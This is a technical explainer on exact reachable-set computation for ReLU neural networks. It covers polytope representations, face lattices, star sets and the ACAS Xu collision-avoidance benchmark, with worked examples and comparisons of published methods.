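# Exact Reachable-Set Computation for Neural Networks with Polytopes and Star Sets

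## What a reachable set is and what it can prove

Exact reachability analysis is a method for proving statements about neural networks. It computes the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs, usually an infinite one. If a safety rule forbids none of those outputs, the rule holds for every input in the set, including those nobody has tried. Testing canngive this assurance, because it covers finitely many points and the network may behave differently between them. The method suits networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLU units, which compute a function with two straight pieces. The outputs of such a network always form a finite collection of flat-sided shapes, and a computer can describe each shape by a list of numbers.

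*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) groups the verification methods it surveys into reachability, optimisation and search. Optimisation methods write the network as constraints, while search methods look for a case that breaks the rule. Many tools combine these approaches.

### The network, the two sets and the question

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry separately, here ReLU (rectified linear unit), which is max(0, x): it keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. For a network with k layers and input x,

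h₀ = x
hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k − 1
y = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. A neuron is on when the input to its ReLU is positive and off when that input is negative. At zero, both cases give the same result, so either label works.

A verification problem consists of the network f, an input set I and an unsafe set U. I contains the inputs of interest, and U contains the outputs that the rule forbids. Linear inequalities define both sets, with I = {x : Ax ≤ g} and U = {y : Cy ≤ d}. The input set is also bounded, which makes it a polytope, the generalization of polygons and flat-faced solids to any number of dimensions. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input.

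The reachable set f(I) = {f(x) : x ∈ I} is the set of all outputs that the network f produces from the input set I. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) frames verification as checking whether f(I) ∩ U is empty, where U is the set of forbidden outputs. If it is empty, the network is safe on I. Otherwise, some input in I produces a forbidden output, and that input is a counterexample.

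Some rules combine several conditions, for instance that output 1 be smaller than both output 2 and output 3. An output breaks such a rule if it fails any one condition, so the forbidden outputs form a union of half-spaces (a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary). The verifier checks the reachable set against each half-space in turn.

### Exact sets, larger sets and linear programs

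A verifier returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "safe" when a violation exists. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns a correct "safe" or "unsafe". A computed set is exact if it equals the true reachable set. An over-approximation is a simpler set that contains the true one and possibly other points.

Over-approximations take less computation than exact sets and are still sound, because if the larger set misses U, the true set does too. But if the larger set touches U, the overlap may lie entirely outside the true set, so a tool that reported a violation could be raising a false alarm about a network that obeys the rule. An exact set removes this doubt. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give two further reasons to compute the exact set despite the extra computation.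 It shows how much a given over-approximation exaggerates, which can't be measured without the true set, and it can be traced back to the complete set of inputs that break the rule, whereas most verifiers stop at a single counterexample.

These methods rely mostly on linear programs (LPs), which maximise a linear function of some variables subject to a list of linear inequalities. An LP solver returns the maximum and a point that attains it, or reports that no point satisfies all the inequalities. To find out whether one flat-sided piece of the reachable set touches U, a program checks whether any point satisfies the inequalities of both. To find out whether a neuron can switch on, it maximises the input to that neuron's ReLU. LPs can be solved in polynomial time, which makes them easy by the standards of the subject. However, a ReLU is not linear, so a whole network cannot be written directly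 as an LP.

### Why the output set is a union of polytopes

We can get around this by fixing an activation pattern, which records whether each neuron is on or off. A neuron that is on copies its input and one that is off outputs zero, and both operations are linear. Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then hᵢ = Dᵢ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), and substituting each layer into the next gives a single affine function (linear plus a constant) for the whole network, y = Mx + m.

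This formula is valid only for the inputs that produce the pattern. The value entering each first-layer neuron is an affine function of x, so the condition that the neuron is on or off is one linear inequality in x. Once the first layer's on/off states are fixed, the same holds for every neuron in the second layer, and so on through the network. A network with N neurons therefore gives N linear inequalities, and the points of I that satisfy them all form a smaller polytope, the linear region of that pattern. Neighbouring regions share a boundary, and their formulas agree there.

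An affine function sends a polytope to a polytope. There are at most 2ᴺ patterns, and usually far fewer occur, because most combinations of inequalities contradict one another. Hence

f(I) = (M₁R₁ + m₁) ∪ (M₂R₂ + m₂) ∪ … ∪ (MₚRₚ + mₚ),

where R₁, …, Rₚ are the regions that contain at least one input. Every exact reachability method computes this union in one form or another. The early ones stored the pieces as ordinary polytopes, which made the affine step expensive.

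Inside a single region the safety question is an LP, so the difficulty comes from the number of regions. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the question can be decided in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. For networks in general, deciding whether some input reaches the unsafe set is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) announced this result in *Reluplex*, but their proof was flawed. Sälzer and Lange repaired it and showed that the problem stays hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Unless P = NP, every complete verifier will therefore take more than polynomial time on some networks, and the practical question is how well it performs on the networks people care about.

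### A network with two hidden neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand shows all of this. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, so the input set is a square. Its two hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). All four possible activation patterns occur, because the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern, that meet at the centre.

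| First neuron | Second neuron | Linear region | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right triangle: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | [0, 2] |
| on | off | top triangle: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] |
| off | on | bottom triangle: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | [0, 2] |
| off | off | left triangle: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | {0} |

Each range comes from two small LPs. For the right triangle, a solver maximises and minimises 2x₁ under the two inequalities in the table and the limits of the square. The maximum is 2, reached anywhere on the edge x₁ = 1, and the minimum is 0, reached at the centre. The reachable set is the union of the four ranges, which is exactly the interval [0, 2]. Three of the four ranges are the same interval. Such overlap is typical, since different input regions can map to the same outputs, but an exact method still has to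 process each region.

Suppose a rule forbids outputs of 3 or more. The largest output in the exact set is 2, so the network is safe. A method that needs less computation might track only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2], so each ReLU gives something in [0, 2], and adding the two intervals yields [0, 4]. This is a correct over-approximation, but it overlaps the forbidden outputs, so the method must return "unknown". The interval is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, when in fact z₁ equals 2 only at the corner (1, 1), where z₂ is 0. If the rule instead forbids outputs of 1.5 or more, the network is unsafe, and the input (1, 0), with output 2, is a counterexample.

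### ACAS Xu

The standard test for exact methods comes from ACAS Xu, the variant of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which means no turn is necessary, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its designers computed a score for every advisory in every situation on a fine grid and stored the scores in a table.

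The table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, and it still needed more than 2 gigabytes after thinning. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimated that older certified aircraft hardware required it to be under 120 megabytes. Julian, Lopez and colleagues had earlier trained one large network to imitate the table, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. But that network took about fifty times as long as a table lookup, so the 2018 paper replaced it with 45 small networks, only one of which runs at a time.

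The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. In the benchmark version, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs (300 in all) and five outputs, one score per advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Together the networks occupy about 3 megabytes.

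These networks are a prototype. The system in operation uses certified tables, which the networks do not reproduce especially closely. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states where no turn is necessary, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of the states where one is.

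Proving a property of a single network run does not prove that aircraft stay apart, because a real encounter involves a new advisory every second and both aircraft move in between. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated a million whole encounters for each of eight set-ups. With both aircraft at the same altitude, they found rare collisions in every set-up. Bak and Tran (2022) found the complete loop unsafe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. The networks are useful as a shared benchmark because they are small enough for exact methods to finish but large enough to be difficult for them.

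Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks, and five of them come up most often in work on exact reachability.

| Property | Encounter | Requirement | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 feet away and far slower than the own aircraft | The score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | all 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest (worst) score | 36 |
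| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest (best) score | 42 |
| 7 | Any encounter at all, with 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | 1 |
| 9 | Slow intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, ahead and slightly to the right, after a "weak right" advisory | Strong left has the lowest score | 1 |

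Later studies often run properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which makes 180 cases. (Property 4 resembles property 3, with an intruder that is flying away but more slowly.)

Each requirement translates into an unsafe set. For property 3, this set contains the outputs where the clear-of-conflict score is no greater than any of the other four, so four inequalities describe it. Property 9 fails if any other advisory scores no higher than strong left, which gives four separate half-spaces to check.

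The result of checking a property is only as meaningful as the property itself. Property 2 was false on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tried, but they judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Bak and colleagues point out a different problem with Property 1. It limits a score to 1,500, but the absolute size of a score doesn't affect the choice of advisory, and on one of the networks that score never reaches 1. A crude over-approximation can prove such a property quickly, while a method that visits every region gets no benefit from the wide margin.

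Properties 3 and 9 hold on every network in the table's last column. Property 7 is hard to check because its input set is the network's entire input range, which contains a huge number of regions. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' constraint solver, timed out on it. Bak and colleagues later used exact enumeration to show that the property is false. Their program went through hundreds of millions of activation patterns before it found an input that violates the property.

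## Representing polytopes by half-spaces or by vertices

A program that computes the reachable set carries polytopes through the network one layer at a time, so it has to store each polytope as a list of numbers, and there are two classical ways to do this. The half-space representation lists the linear inequalities that bound the polytope, {x : Ax ≤ g}. The vertex representation lists its corner points v₁, …, vₘ. The polytope is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages λ₁v₁ + … + λₘvₘ with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every polytope has both descriptions, but a ReLU layer needs some steps that take one line of code with inequalities and may take exponential time with vertices, and other steps for which the reverse is true.

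### The three operations in a layer

Suppose a polytope contains the values h that leave one layer. The next layer acts on it as follows.

1. Affine map: every point h moves to z = Wh + b.
2. Cut: if neuron i receives both positive and negative inputs on the polytope, the hyperplane zᵢ = 0 divides the polytope in two.
3. Projection: where zᵢ ≤ 0, the ReLU replaces zᵢ by 0, which flattens that part onto the hyperplane. The part where zᵢ ≥ 0 stays as it is.

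The program repeats the cut and the projection for each neuron in the layer. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole polytope needs no cut, so the program first finds the smallest and largest values of zᵢ. Each piece of an ACAS Xu input set passes through 300 neurons, so this sign test runs up to 300 times per piece, and its speed matters a great deal.

### Inequalities are easy to cut and hard to map

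When a polytope is stored as a list of inequalities, cutting it takes almost no computation. The program copies the list and appends zᵢ ≥ 0 to one copy and zᵢ ≤ 0 to the other. Testing the sign of zᵢ takes two linear programs, one that minimises zᵢ under the polytope's inequalities and one that maximises it, as Liu and colleagues describe in their survey.

The affine map is easy if the weight matrix W is invertible. Then h = W⁻¹(z − b), and substituting this into Ah ≤ g gives the new polytope directly:

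{z : AW⁻¹z ≤ g + AW⁻¹b}.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, so x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2. The square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 becomes the diamond −2 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, −2 ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2, which still has four inequalities. A tall matrix with independent columns, such as one that maps 5 inputs to 50 neurons, is nearly as easy to handle. The program can still solve for h, but it must also add equations that restrict z to the subspace of possible outputs.

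The difficulty arises when the map sends different points h to the same z. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network does this when it turns 50 values into 5 scores. ReLU does it too, because each neuron that is off on a piece sets its coordinate to zero, which is a linear map with no inverse. The image is then the set of all z for which a suitable h exists, and the program has to eliminate h to describe that set in terms of z alone.

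The textbook way to do this is Fourier–Motzkin elimination. To remove a variable, the program sorts the inequalities into those that bound it from above and those that bound it from below, then requires every lower bound to be at most every upper bound. For the half of the diamond where z₁ ≤ 0, three inequalities bound z₁ from above (by 0, 2 − z₂ and 2 + z₂) and two bound it from below (by −2 − z₂ and z₂ − 2). Pairing them gives six inequalities without z₁. Two are always true, and the other four are −2 ≤ z₂ and z₂ ≤ 2, each appearing twice.

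The redundancy is harmless here, but in general each variable removed can turn m inequalities into m²/4. Forty inequalities can become 400 after one variable is removed, 40,000 after two and 400 million after three, unless the program removes redundant ones as it goes, which requires solving one LP for each inequality it checks.

The alternative is to compute the vertices, map them, and then compute the inequalities of their convex hull. But the two lists can differ enormously in length. A box in d dimensions has 2d facets (its flat sides of dimension d − 1) and 2ᵈ vertices, so a 20-dimensional box needs 40 inequalities but has 1,048,576 vertices. The d-dimensional relative of the octahedron is the reverse, with 2d vertices and 2ᵈ facets. A method that switches between the lists at every layer may therefore have to compute the longer one each time.

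### The first exact method

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, used inequalities and left these operations to an existing Matlab package, the Multi-Parametric Toolbox. Liu and colleagues later named the method ExactReach. It handles a whole layer at once and distinguishes three cases for the vector z that enters the ReLUs:

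- All entries are positive. The output is z itself.
- No entry is positive. The output is the single point 0.
- Some entries are positive and others are not. The output keeps the positive entries and replaces the rest by zero.

For a layer of n neurons, the mixed case covers 2ⁿ − 2 on/off combinations. With D again the diagonal matrix that marks which neurons are on, the part of an incoming polytope X that follows one combination produces

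Y = {D(Wx + b) : x in X, D(Wx + b) ≥ 0, (I − D)(Wx + b) ≤ 0}.

(The paper's final formulas omit the first D, evidently by mistake, since its derivation and drawings both include the projection.) Each such set is a polytope or empty, and their union is the layer's exact output.

A layer of n neurons can turn N polytopes into as many as N·2ⁿ. Xiang and colleagues tried the method on a network with random weights, three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, starting from the cube [−1, 1]³. The bound for this network is 2⁴⁹ output polytopes, or about 560 trillion. Nearly all the combinations were empty, so there were only 1,250 output polytopes, up from 20 after the first layer. As a check, they ran the network on 8,000 sampled inputs, and every output fell inside the computed set. The computation took 1,238 seconds on a laptop with an Intel Core i5-4200U processor and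 4 gigabytes of memory, and 705 seconds in parallel.

That is about twenty minutes for 49 neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method does not scale, because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with each layer. A more immediate problem is that the published algorithm loops over all 2ⁿ − 2 mixed combinations, including the empty ones. An ACAS Xu layer has 50 neurons, and therefore about 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer testing a million per second would need about 36 years for the first layer.

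Cutting by one neuron at a time avoids this loop, because if a combination is empty after three neurons, the program doesn't extend it to the fourth. If the first layer divides the input set into 100 pieces, the program runs at most 100 × 50 = 5,000 sign tests. The later exact methods mostly work this way.

### Vertices are easy to map and numerous

The steps that take a lot of computation with half-spaces are simple with vertices. An affine map sends the convex hull of a set of points to the convex hull of their images, so the program multiplies each vertex by W and adds b, whether or not W has an inverse. Projection sets one coordinate of each vertex to zero. Some of the resulting points may no longer be corners, but they only take up space.

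When a polytope is stored by its vertices, the sign test needs no LP. A linear function on a polytope takes its largest and smallest values at vertices, so the program only checks coordinate i of each stored point. If all the signs agree, the neuron is stable and no cut follows. If both signs occur, the hyperplane passes through the polytope's interior. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the main argument for storing vertices, because computing bounds on each neuron's input is one of the primary difficulties of reachability analysis and takes up much of the LP solvers' time.

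The drawback is that a polytope can have many vertices. The table gives the size of a box's representation for several numbers of inputs. The last column gives the total number of faces of all dimensions, from vertices and edges up to the box itself.

| Inputs | Facets (inequalities) | Vertices | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 10 | 32 | 243 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion |
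| 784 (an image of 28 × 28 pixels) | 1,568 | about 10²³⁶ | about 10³⁷⁴ |

Whether a program can store a set by its vertices depends mainly on the number of inputs that vary, and the width of the layers has little effect. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network maps the five-dimensional input box into a 50-dimensional space, but the image still has at most five dimensions and 32 vertices, each stored as 50 numbers. Later cuts and maps never raise the dimension of a piece above five. If every pixel of an image may change slightly, the input set has too many vertices for a program to list.

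### Finding the edges

Cutting is where a bare list of vertices falls short. On each side of the hyperplane, the new polytope keeps the old vertices on that side and gains a new one wherever the hyperplane crosses an edge. If neuron i has the value a at one end u of the edge and c at the other end v, with opposite signs, the new vertex is

u + t(v − u), where t = a/(a − c).

A vertex list does not record which pairs of vertices form edges. A program could treat every pair on opposite sides of the hyperplane as an edge and still get the correct convex hull, but it would add many points that are not vertices. For example, cutting a five-dimensional box halfway, parallel to one of its sides, would produce 16 × 16 = 256 points on the hyperplane, only 16 of which are vertices. The list would keep growing with each such cut, making the method impractical after a few.

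*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) stores each polytope as a face lattice, which records all its faces (vertices, edges, polygons and higher-dimensional faces) and which faces contain which others. When a neuron's hyperplane cuts the polytope, the side each vertex lies on determines what happens to each face. A face whose vertices all lie on one side goes to that side unchanged. A face with vertices strictly on both sides splits in two and creates a new face of one dimension lower on the hyperplane, so cutting an edge creates a vertex and cutting a polygon creates an edge. Each half then has a complete face lattice that can be used for the next neuron.

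In the running example, the first cut divides the square along the hyperplane z₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 0. At the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), z₁ equals 2, 0, 0 and −2. The hyperplane passes through two corners, and no edge has a positive value at one end and a negative value at the other, so the cut creates no new vertices. It adds one edge between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which splits the square into two triangles.

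The triangle on the positive side has vertices (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The second neuron's input, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, equals 2, −2 and 0 at these points. It changes sign along the edge from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so a new vertex appears at t = 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2, which is (0, 0). The cut from (0, 0) to (1, 1) divides the triangle in two. Both neurons are on in the triangle (1, −1), (1, 1), (0, 0), and only the first is on in the triangle (−1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0). The output at the vertices is 2, 2 and 0 in the first triangle and 0, 2 and 0 in the second. Both ranges are [0, 2], as before, but finding them this way required no LP.

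Where z₁ is negative, the program sets it to zero. In the coordinates (z₁, z₂), the triangle with vertices (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0) collapses onto the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2), and its third vertex lands in the middle. The face lattice remains valid if it describes the piece of the input set rather than its flattened image. The network is affine on that piece, so a hyperplane that cuts the image also cuts the piece, and the values at the piece's vertices determine where the cut falls.

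A full lattice is bulky, however, as the last column of the table above suggests. Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, replaced it with a table of zeros and ones. The facet-vertex incidence matrix has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 where the facet contains the vertex. For the first triangle above, it is:

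| Facet | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix determines the edges, because two vertices form an edge exactly when no third vertex lies on every facet they share. Here (1, −1) and (−1, 1) share the facet x₁ + x₂ = 0, which does not contain (1, 1), so they form an edge. The cut along x₁ = x₂ creates a new vertex on that edge. The matrix for the right-hand half loses the row for x₂ = 1, because that line touches the half only at a vertex, and gains a row for x₁ = x₂.

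A five-dimensional box needs a matrix with 10 rows, one per facet, and 32 columns, one per vertex, instead of a lattice with 243 faces. Yang and colleagues stress in their repair paper that an affine map changes the coordinates of the vertices but not the matrix. They also use the matrix to trace a violation back to the inputs that cause it.

A method can also store only the vertices and recompute the edges in every layer. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) does this with a method called Exact Polytope Network Mapping. For each pair of vertices, a solver checks whether the pair's midpoint is a weighted average of the other vertices and just one of the pair. The midpoint of an edge can't be such an average, so the program accepts the pair as an edge if none exists. It then finds where the edges cross the hyperplanes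 zᵢ = 0 and adds the origin if the polytope contains it. It sorts all these points by their signs into one group per on/off combination, applies the ReLU and discards the points that are no longer vertices.

The solver is therefore needed again, this time to find edges instead of bounds. Each edge test is an LP with one additional binary variable, and the 32 vertices of an ACAS Xu input box already form 496 pairs, of which 80 are edges.

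The published steps also miss some corners. They compute the edges once per layer, before any cut, so they find where a hyperplane crosses an original edge but not where two cuts cross inside the polytope. With two inputs and two neurons, the only such crossing is the origin, which the program adds separately. With three neurons, adding the origin is not enough. If their three lines form a small triangle in the middle of a square, the triangle touches none of the square's edges, so no point falls into its group and the result omits that piece. A verifier that loses pieces can declare an unsafe network safe. Cutting by one neuron at a time and updating the edges after each cut, as face-lattice methods do, finds these corners too.

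### Running times on the aircraft networks

All three ways of tracking edges suit only networks with few inputs. The face lattice becomes impractical first as inputs are added, since a box with 20 varying inputs already has about 3.5 billion faces. Yang et al. and Zago et al. both timed their programs on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs.

The repair paper reports timings for the incidence matrix on HorizontalCAS, a family of 45 300-ReLU networks related to ACAS Xu that Yang and colleagues trained themselves. On a ten-core Intel Core i9-10900K with 128 gigabytes of memory, a version that first discards safe pieces with a quick over-approximation was about five times as fast as the purely exact version and used half the memory. These figures measure the benefit of discarding pieces early, not how the matrix compares with other representations, and they do not apply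 to the original ACAS Xu networks.

Zago and colleagues checked property 1 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, allowing 24 hours for each. They used an Intel Xeon E5-2630 v4 with 40 logical processors.

| Method | Approach | "Safe" | "Violated" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Polytope Network Mapping | exact, vertices | 43 | 0 | 2 |
| ExactReach | exact, inequalities | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| MaxSens | over-approximation | 0 | 45 | 0 |
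| Ai2 | over-approximation | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| NSVerify | integer programming | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Duality | bounds from optimisation | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Reluplex, new run | constraint solving | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Reluplex, as first published | constraint solving | 41 | 0 | 4 |

The comparison with ExactReach is the most informative because both methods compute the same kind of set, and one of them finished none of the networks. The two over-approximations reported violations that do not exist, since at least 41 of the 45 networks satisfy the property according to the original Reluplex results. The Reluplex rows are somewhat suspect. All the programs in this experiment were written in Julia, and Liu and colleagues describe the Julia versions that accompany their survey as pedagogical. Slow teaching code probably explains why Reluplex solved 41 cases in the original experiments and none here. The 43 "safe"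 verdicts count as proofs only if the program that produced them does not have the same gap as the published steps.

Zago and colleagues also built an approximate version, which replaces all the pieces after each layer with their common convex hull. On the network they examined, it was slower than the exact method, even though it tracks one polytope instead of many. At the input to the third layer, the exact method had 149 polytopes with a total of 2,502 vertices, or about 17 each. The approximate method had a single polytope with 313,286 vertices, and so about 49 billion pairs of vertices to test for edges.

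Merging reduces the number of polytopes but increases the number of vertices, probably because it can raise the dimension. Each exact piece is at most five-dimensional, but different pieces lie in different five-dimensional slices of the 50-dimensional space, so their convex hull can extend in many more directions.

Vertex methods thus perform the sign test by checking a list of vertices instead of solving LPs, which is practical only when the list is short. The list is short enough for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but becomes too long well before the hundreds of inputs of even a small image. Star sets keep the inequalities and store the affine map separately, which avoids both the variable elimination and the 2ᵈ vertices, but the sign test again requires LPs.

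## Star sets and the exact ReLU step

A star set stores a polytope as a list of linear inequalities and an affine map that takes the points that satisfy them to their values at the current layer. Applying a layer's weights and biases changes only the map, and cutting the set along a neuron's hyperplane only adds one inequality to the list.

### The definition

A star set, or star, has a centre c, a basis matrix V and a predicate P. The centre is a point with n coordinates. The matrix has n rows and m columns, and the predicate is a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on m variables α = (α₁, …, αₘ). The star (c, V, P) stands for the set

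{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

The columns of V are the basis vectors, although they need not be independent and there may be more of them than coordinates.

Any polytope {x : Ax ≤ g} can be written as a star with c = 0, V the identity matrix and the predicate Aα ≤ g, so α = x. An exact method stores its input set in this form and keeps the same variables α through the whole network. In every layer, α identifies a point of the input set, and c + Vα gives the values the network has computed from that point so far.

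If the predicate only confines each variable to an interval, the star is a zonotope, which is an affine image of a box. Liu and colleagues note that a star can represent any zonotope but does not have to be symmetric. This matters when a neuron cuts the set, because the pieces may not be symmetric. For example, half a square cut along the diagonal is a star but not a zonotope, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

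### Mapping and cutting a star

Both operations take one line to prove.

- Affine map. Since W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α, the image of the star (c, V, P) under z = Wx + b is the star (Wc + b, WV, P).
- Cut. A point c + Vα satisfies Hx ≤ g exactly when (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, so the part of the star inside this half-space is the star with the same c and V and this inequality added to P.

The first line holds for every matrix W, even one with no inverse. A star keeps α, so the program has no variables to eliminate and only multiplies two matrices. A star also doesn't list vertices, so even a box of 784 pixel values is easy to store. In a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, a star consists of 50 numbers for the centre, a 50 × 5 matrix, the 10 inequalities of the input box, and one more inequality for each cut so far.

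In return, the program has to solve an optimisation problem to learn almost anything about the set. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, write out the two most common cases. If Vᵢ is row i of V, coordinate i of the star ranges from

cᵢ + min Vᵢα to cᵢ + max Vᵢα,

where α runs over the solutions of the predicate. Each end takes one LP. The star is empty exactly when its predicate has no solution, which takes one more LP to check. Even testing whether a given point belongs to the star requires an LP, since the program has to find a suitable α. With inequalities on x itself, it would just substitute the point.

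The sign test therefore takes two LPs per neuron, as with the half-space representation. A star that passes through all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network can need 600 LPs for its bounds alone. Exact analysis never adds variables, so each LP stays small, with five variables and at most 310 inequalities.

Tran and colleagues' star-based toolbox, presented in *NNV* (2020), avoids some of these LPs by first estimating each neuron's range from the ranges of the individual variables αⱼ. This takes only additions and multiplications. The estimate may be too wide, but if it lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and needs no LP.

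### Stars before neural networks

Stars come from the study of linear dynamical systems, in which the rate of change of each quantity is a linear function of the current values, possibly plus a constant. A typical safety question is whether such a system can reach a forbidden state from some state in a given starting set.

One established approach followed every vertex of the initial set through time, but the number of vertices can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) introduced generalized star sets to avoid this in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*. They relied on the superposition principle, by which the trajectory from any starting point is a combination of the trajectories from the centre and from the tip of each basis vector, with the same coefficients α. An n-dimensional system therefore needs only n + 1 simulations.

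In their example, a car accelerates at 2 units. Its speed and position both start between 2 and 4, so the initial star has speed 3 + α₁ and position 3 + α₂, with α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. Two time units later, the speed is 7 + α₁ and the position is 13 + 2α₁ + α₂. The centre and basis vectors have changed, but the limits on α have not. If the initial set were a disc instead of a square, the new centre and basis vectors would be the same and only the predicate would differ.

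Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, extended the method to systems with outside inputs, such as control signals or disturbances, that can change at every time step. Each step then adds another set of possible displacements. To add two stars, the program adds their centres, places their basis matrices side by side and combines their predicates. The result can have more basis vectors than coordinates, so Bak and Duggirala removed the 2016 definition's limit on the number of basis vectors. They also restricted predicates to linear inequalities, which reduced the safety check to an LP. Their largest test system had 10,914 dimensions, about a hundred times as many as existing tools could handle.

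Tran and colleagues adopted this definition for neural networks, with layers in place of time steps. The relaxed limit on basis vectors is necessary here too, because some of their networks take a 784-pixel image and return a single number, so an output star has one coordinate and 784 basis vectors. The main difference is that a ReLU can split a star in two, whereas a linear system with no outside inputs produces only one star from each star at each time step.

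### The exact layer algorithm

The algorithm takes the stars output by one layer and computes the stars output by the next. It processes each input star (c, V, P) as follows.

1. It applies the weights and biases, which gives (Wc + b, WV, P).
2. It finds the smallest and largest input to each neuron by solving LPs over P.
3. If the smallest input to neuron i is at least zero, the ReLU changes nothing, and the star stays as it is.
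4. If the largest input is at most zero, the ReLU sets coordinate i to zero on the whole star. The program multiplies c and V by M, the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry replaced by 0. This clears entry i of the centre and row i of the basis matrix.
5. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and the program makes two copies of the star. It adds the inequality xᵢ ≥ 0 to one predicate and xᵢ ≤ 0 to the other, both rewritten in terms of α. It then multiplies the centre and basis matrix of the second copy by M.

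The program takes the neurons one at a time and applies steps 3 to 5 to every star that the previous neurons have produced. After the last neuron, the collected stars form the exact output of the layer. (Tran and colleagues write the second condition in step 5 as xᵢ < 0. LPs do not accept strict inequalities, so in practice both copies include the boundary, where the two cases agree.)

*Star Set Reachability*, a page in VeriVITAL's toolbox documentation, describes the last operation as setting a generator column to zero, but it should be a row. A column of V holds the effect of one variable αⱼ on all the neurons, so clearing it would change the values of neurons unrelated to the cut.

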